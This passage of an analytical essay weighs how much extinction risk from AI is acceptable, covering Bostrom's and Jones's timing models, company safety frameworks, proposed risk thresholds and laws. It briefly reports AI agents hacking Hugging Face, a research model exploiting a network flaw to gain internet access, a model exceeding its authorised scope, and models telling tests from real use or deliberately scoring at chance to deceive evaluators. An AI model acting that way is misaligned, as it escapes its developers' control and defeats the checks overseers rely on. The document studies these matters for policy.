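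Some of Bostrom's other assumptions make his model more cautious. If people care 3% less about each successive year of their future, they should never accept a 50% risk that nobody can reduce. People may also value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and he includes a mild version of this preference in his model.

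A stronger version would hold that anyone who reaches 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. This would make the best launch date much later. Bostrom thinks the idea probably appeals to people largely because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

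### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom leaves out everyone who might be born later, and including them could reverse his conclusion. Suppose humanity could survive for another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time, each living to 80, for a total of 100 trillion future people. At today's death rate, delaying AI for a year leads to about 62 million deaths. If the delay reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 100 million future lives on average. If only the eight billion people alive today counted, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to offset the 62 million deaths, about 12,500 times the reduction needed when future people count.

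Jones finds the same pattern. If AI doesn't reduce mortality and society gives the future almost as much weight as the present, the acceptable risk falls to nearly zero, even in return for infinite wealth. But if AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because later generations would live longer too. The risk is this high partly because he assumes that the birth rate stays fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with the same number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

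Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued about the omission. One said nearly all politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death, even though nobody alive would lose a year of life. Another replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, since they have fewer children than ever and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. This commenter also cited a survey in which people, when asked directly, didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad.

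Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving only their current citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. He described this paper as working out what a single moral position implies, and he has analysed the opposite view in earlier papers.

The best argument for Bostrom's position is that people who are never born lose nothing, unlike people who die of cancer. But someone who finds this persuasive can still give future people some weight. If each of the 100 trillion future people counted for a thousandth of a living person, together they would count for 12 times the present population. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by 0.06 percentage points. Bostrom's limits follow only if we give future people almost no weight, and few of the people who would live with the decision are likely to accept that.

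Concern for future people doesn't always favour delay, though. War and engineered diseases could also end humanity, and Bostrom thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent them. If those dangers carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year and AI would remove them, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least that much to avoid raising the total risk of extinction.

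### One person's gain and another's death

Both models add up gains and losses across people, so a large gain for some can outweigh death for others. For example, Bostrom considers a case in which AI adds 20 years to everyone's life but carries a 30% risk of extinction. The average person's expected remaining years rise from 40 to 42 (0.7 × 60). An old woman with ten years left gains more, since hers rise to 21. But a child's fall from 75 to 66.5 (0.7 × 95), and the child has no way to refuse the launch.

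The benefits might also reach only a few people. If a tenth of humanity got 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, average life expectancy would still rise at any extinction risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would bear that risk and get nothing in return. Hansson would reject this arrangement because their exposure doesn't work to their advantage.

Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that anyone who gives priority to the worst off should therefore favour moving faster. Jones similarly notes that poor people might accept larger gambles for a higher standard of living, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

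Stopping AI also imposes a risk without consent. A patient who would accept a 10% risk of extinction for a cure can't opt out of a global ban, and may die because of it, so consent alone can't settle the question. But a ban leaves that patient with the illness they already had, while a launch could kill a healthy child who didn't want to take the risk. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and neither model makes that distinction.

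The models also don't distinguish between losing a tenth of the population and a 10% chance of losing everyone. Jones points out that many people consider these different, and that accounting for this could lower the limits.

### Whether waiting would help

The strongest case for delay doesn't depend on how much future generations matter. If a few years of work could reduce the risk from 20% to 2%, launching early would expose everyone to a largely avoidable chance of death. Jones leaves safety research out of his model, but writes that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further and only then do calculations like his. In a 2024 post, Houlden added pauses to the model from *The AI Dilemma*. After he later corrected an error in his code, pausing was the best option in some cases.

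Bostrom also recommends a pause in many of his scenarios, but usually a short one that begins once a company can build the dangerous system. He expects safety research to progress fastest then, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore favors developing the technology quickly and then waiting months or a few years before deploying it widely. Under the best policy, the launch date would depend on safety tests, coming sooner if the system passed and later if it kept failing.

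He also lists many ways in which a pause could backfire:

- Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when it ends.
- Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it.
- A temporary pause could become permanent.

He thinks the least risky kind of pause is for the leading company to use up some of its lead, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any lead is now only a few months, which is too short for the longer waits his model sometimes recommends.

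Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks he could die in an AI catastrophe, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Still, his advice to move quickly depends heavily on people being able to pause later. If competition makes a pause impossible, moving quickly only brings the danger sooner, and researchers lose the period in which he expects them to make the most progress.

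### Deciding with invented numbers

Jones says that the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his simpler model are "completely made up". With γ = 1, the model implies that society should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1%, but never start it if the risk is 2%. No survey or forecasting method can reliably distinguish between those two risks, so the model alone is not enough to make the decision.

His richer model and Bostrom's first calculation avoid some of this difficulty because they work out how much risk would be worth taking without assuming how much there is. Deciding whether to proceed still requires an estimate of the actual risk. The 5% from the 2023 survey is almost the same as Jones's limit of 4.9% for faster growth alone, so a small change in either could reverse the decision. The benefits are also uncertain. Bostrom's limit of 97% assumes that people would gain 1,400 years of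 life, which has no precedent in medicine, and it falls to 33% if they gain only 20 years.

Even so, rough numbers can show which disagreements matter. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 35% should reject the gamble in every case in Jones's table where γ is 2 or 3, even if AI brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate. Someone who puts it at 1% should accept in every case, unless they give much more weight to future generations or think that waiting would reduce the risk. People with estimates in between should settle how much, if at all, AI would lengthen lives before they argue about a percentage point of risk.

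A company that launches an AI model accepts some risk whether or not anyone has estimated it, so refusing to use uncertain probabilities doesn't avoid the choice. But the people who stand to profit from a launch shouldn't choose the numbers. With Jones's model, a company could justify a 2% risk or a 50% one by changing γ and its forecast of medical progress, and nobody could yet prove it wrong.

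## What companies and laws have written down

AI companies have mostly avoided choosing such numbers, and their safety frameworks use capability thresholds instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such frameworks by the Seoul summit.

Companies prefer these thresholds mainly because abilities are easier to test than risk. A company can give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, but the risk also depends on the attackers and their targets, which that count doesn't measure. Koessler and colleagues compare three bases for a limit. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. Abilities are a better guide and still fairly easy to measure. Risk itself is what people care about, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only to pick out models that deserve a closer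 look. The EU AI Act does roughly this by placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

A company that uses capability thresholds still has to judge how much risk to tolerate, but the judgement is harder to see. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example.

### From test result to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two main capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

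A model at this level needs stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, though it can also decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

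OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities.

At several points, OpenAI had to judge what was tolerable. When it defined Critical, it decided that weaker hacking abilities needed fewer safeguards. When it interpreted the tests, it had to decide what counted as "many well-protected systems". Most importantly, it judged that the safeguards were good enough.

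If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse the model, ten get through when criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and 1,000 get through when they make 100,000. Judging whether 99% is enough therefore requires estimating the number of attempts and the damage from each, which capability thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary. None of the 12 companies in the grading study had set a measurable standard for these safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users can get around them.

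"Critical" therefore doesn't mean "intolerable". In November OpenAI released another model at the same level, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers for authorised security work. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026), OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They had also used it to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux findings to the software's maintainers, with proposed fixes. A criminal could use the same ability to attack the software before anyone fixes it, so whether the risk is tolerable depends heavily on who gets access.

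### Choosing the risk first

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a risk threshold first and use it to choose their capability thresholds. A company would state how much risk it will accept, then work out how an AI ability could lead to harm and at what level of ability the risk would exceed that limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would rely mainly on it when deciding whether to release a model.

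Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. (These figures are invented.) Specialists estimate that five groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. If the model raises that chance to p, it adds a yearly risk of about:

5 × (p − 1/100,000)

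This stays within the limit if p is no more than 3 in 100,000. The model may therefore at most triple an attacker's chance of success, and the company needs a test that detects when a model can triple it.

This method makes the company consider how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how probable the harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance if the likely attackers have no access to the model. The method also measures different dangers on one scale. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately might accept ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other without noticing.

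A limit chosen in advance also makes it harder for a company to declare an estimate acceptable after seeing it. But a company that can't move the limit has more reason to lower the estimate. Honest estimates can also be badly wrong. If 50 groups a year attempted an attack instead of five, the limit would allow the model to raise each group's chance of success by only 20%, not 200%. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds and release decisions, not determine them automatically. They would rely more on risk thresholds if the estimates improved.

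### "Good, not perfect"

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that companies and governments shouldn't wait for better estimates before setting thresholds. They call for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and low enough to leave a margin for error. They propose thresholds for eight categories of risk, and the table gives a shortened version of one from each.

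| Category | The risk is intolerable if the model… |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | is substantially more useful than existing sources for planning or carrying out an attack |
| Cyberattacks | can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Autonomy | can copy itself or escape from its developer's computers |
| Persuasion and manipulation | makes fraud by stolen information or cloned identities more effective than current methods |
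| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators |
| Toxicity | complies with requests for illegal toxic content |
| Discrimination | exceeds industry limits on bias and causes substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace so many jobs that large groups have no means to live on |

These thresholds vary widely in strictness. Taken literally, a model poses an intolerable risk once it complies with a request for illegal content, but its effect on jobs becomes intolerable only when large groups are destitute. None of the eight specifies a likelihood. Raman and colleagues expect others to add one, and their examples of more complete thresholds use the placeholders "x%" and "y%".

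It's also unclear what should happen when a model crosses one of these thresholds. Raman and colleagues write that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, which matches HSE's usage. But they write that some thresholds should lead to more risk management instead of an immediate halt, which makes those thresholds warnings that the risk may become intolerable.

They work out the weapons threshold in more detail. Researchers ask two groups of people to plan an attack, one with only the internet and the other with the internet and the model, and experts rate the plans. The model's risk is intolerable if, at any stage of the attack, it does one of the following:

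- It raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the plan's accuracy, completeness or another key quality by at least 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100.
- If the experts use some other measure, it brings non-experts at least halfway to expert level, and the gain is at least 10 points.

The 25-point figure roughly matches a warning line Anthropic used in its own tests. Anthropic's more serious "red line" was the point at which a non-expert reached expert level. Raman and colleagues want to stop well before that, partly because users can often get around safeguards. A developer also cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run it.

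Suppose plans score 30 on average without the model and 48 with it. The 18-point gain is below the threshold, but if the trial was small, the true gain might be anywhere from 5 to 31 points. Raman and colleagues would then want a larger trial before anyone concluded that the model was below the threshold.

Even a precise result could mislead, because small gains at several stages multiply. Suppose an attack has four stages and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all four is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. If the model raises each chance to 30%, the chance of completing all four rises to 0.3^4, or 81 in 10,000. The attack is then 81 times as likely to succeed, although no stage has gained the 25 points needed to cross the first threshold.

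Raman and colleagues tell evaluators to consider how abilities combine, but a 25-point limit would be far too high for the whole attack. If five groups a year attempted an attack, a 25-point increase in their chance of success would add more than one successful attack a year. A company that had started from an acceptable number of deaths, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, would probably have noticed that the limit was too high.

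For deception, the Berkeley proposal's warning sign is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, because a model that can do this could behave well only during tests. Guessing would be right half the time, so Raman and colleagues suggest treating the risk as intolerable once a model answers correctly 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that its aims are safe. They have little confidence in this figure, because a deceptive model could answer randomly on purpose and score 50%.

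### What five companies wrote

The table compares five companies' frameworks, using wording that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* collected from the versions available in 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own.

| Company | Harm it wants to prevent | Likelihood it accepts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
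| Anthropic | "Catastrophic harm" | Not stated | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated | Leadership, which the board can overrule |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", not defined | Not stated | Unnamed governance bodies review the framework |
| Meta | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | Not stated | A leadership team |
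| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated | Unclear |

An attack that killed 500 people would meet xAI's definition but not OpenAI's, unless it also injured many more or caused enormous damage. Neither company has a complete risk threshold, because neither gives a likelihood. xAI's figure of 100 deaths is consistent with accepting either a 1% or a one-in-a-million chance of such an attack each year.

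xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities.

### Low marks for stated risk tolerance

The study graded the frameworks of 12 companies, including these five, on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a researcher at SaferAI scored each company from 0% to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A definite promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

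Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the highest score among the 12 on each criterion would score 54% overall, so most could improve a lot by copying one another.

Meta scored 22% on setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while nearly all the other companies scored below 10%. Meta scored 75% on describing in words which outcomes it would not accept. But no company combined a severity with a probability, and none documented how it had decided what to tolerate. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that a model acts against its developers' wishes, and called its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

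The graders looked only at the companies' frameworks, so the scores don't show how safe the companies are. The graders gave no credit for unpublished precautions and took no marks off for broken promises. They also checked whether a company had thresholds, but not whether the thresholds were sensible. SaferAI's researchers helped develop the standard behind the criteria, and SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

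Other graders have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%. The finding that no company states an acceptable probability is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

### Banned practices and published promises

The EU AI Act uses "unacceptable risk" for a group of banned practices, not for a level of risk. Article 5 forbids practices such as social scoring and the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. A company can't defend a banned practice by showing that the chance of harm is one in a million. Britain's ban on 2-naphthylamine didn't depend on a numerical limit either. This approach suits practices that legislators can identify in advance, but it's much harder to apply to a model that can do thousands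 of things, most of them harmless.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must instead assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a safety framework. Under the code, developers set their own criteria for accepting a risk, may proceed only if they judge that the model meets them, and must explain their decisions to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

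A December 2024 draft of the code, which Raman and colleagues quote, asked developers to say when they would stop because they couldn't keep a risk below an unacceptable level. It also asked when they would stop because they hadn't appropriately mitigated a risk already below that level. The second request resembles the duty in HSE's middle zone, which the Seoul commitments lack.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. It also banned the release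 of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

An attack that killed 80 people could therefore count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 but not under xAI's framework. SB 53 uses the 50-death threshold to define catastrophic risk, but it doesn't forbid companies to run such a risk or set a maximum probability for it. It requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it's still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

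### When a model nears the threshold

In 2026 two companies revised their rules as the decisions those rules covered became more pressing. Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It replaced that policy in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors.

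Anthropic might therefore pause a model if its closest competitor were two years behind, but continue with the same model and safeguards if the competitor were a month behind. That could be reasonable if a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead. But a company that will run a risk whenever a competitor is close does not regard that risk as intolerable by HSE's definition.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun to rewrite its framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. The version that SaferAI graded committed OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical thresholds. It detailed the security needed for High models but not for Critical ones.

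OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also introduced new monitoring, which Constantin reports added about 20% in computing overhead. Four days after restarting the large run, it declared Astra Critical. OpenAI may have kept its promise if "halt" meant "stop until the safeguards are ready", but not if it meant "go no further than this level".

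Companies sometimes have good reason to change their frameworks. After OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, for example, the old precautions clearly needed improvement. But outsiders can tell an improvement from a weaker promise only if the company publishes both versions and explains the change.

OpenAI was stricter with its next model. It shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A capability threshold alone might have allowed the release, because the problem was the model's behaviour rather than its capability. The decision also shows that a company can hold back a valuable product without a numerical limit, but it gives outsiders little idea of what OpenAI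 would accept. They can't tell, for example, whether OpenAI would release a model that exceeded its authority in one test out of 10,000.

Another warning had come on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. A research model in training exploited a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though a person still has to decide when to give that order.

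OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's protections from training to release, including isolated test environments, checks on the model's behaviour, blocking and monitoring. IT之家 reports that OpenAI also requires safety cases, with stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training, and expects this to slow its releases.

### Who should set the limit

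Companies have good reasons to want discretion. Models and tests change every few months, so a threshold written this year may be useless next year. GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that there may be a reason to stop that isn't on any list of dangerous abilities.

These reasons support flexibility about tests and safeguards, but much less about the amount of harm a company may risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on risk doesn't specify which safeguards companies must use, so it may last longer than a list of required measures. A company could change its tests every month under the same limit.

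Critics of discretion mainly worry that companies profit from the releases they judge. Phrases such as "as appropriate" also make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to show later that it broke a commitment. Experts largely share the worry about profit. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey. The table shows some other results.

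| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include researchers, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk thresholds should inform release decisions | 1.22 |
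| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |

The experts wanted an upper limit but were evenly balanced on whether it should be binding, mainly because they didn't trust the risk estimates. They were also neutral, at −0.02, about Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour. Basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, got moderate support overall. Participants from the private sector, which would have to carry out the recommendation, gave it −0.08, while the other participants gave it 0.70.

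The survey has several weaknesses. Fewer than half of the people invited took part, and only 116 finished. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed thresholds were worth having when they wrote the questions. Schuett also co-wrote the proposal by Koessler and colleagues, so the survey isn't fully independent of it. The experts gave public input a lower score (0.66) than input from academics (1.43), and some doubted that the public knew enough to contribute. HSE, by contrast, thought the people who bear the risk should make the final judgement.

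A panel could propose a limit, but only a government could make every developer obey it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, and Raman and colleagues also oppose leaving the job to companies. They note that countries can reasonably differ, since a rich country might recover from damage that would be a catastrophe for a poor one. If so, a government might need to set a stricter limit than the developer's home country does, but would have little power to enforce it against a foreign company.

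The companies have started to give outsiders access to their work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the first phase of independent assessments inside the company, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce took part in November. They evaluate the behaviour of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Such assessors can report that a safeguard fails in one case out of 100, but somebody else has to decide whether that is too often.

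California still lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 fines a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises to keep the yearly chance of 50 deaths below 1 in 100,000 takes on a legal risk that a company promising only "appropriate" safeguards largely avoids. Legislators could remove this advantage of vague promises by requiring every framework to state a severity and a probability, even if they let each company choose the figures at first.
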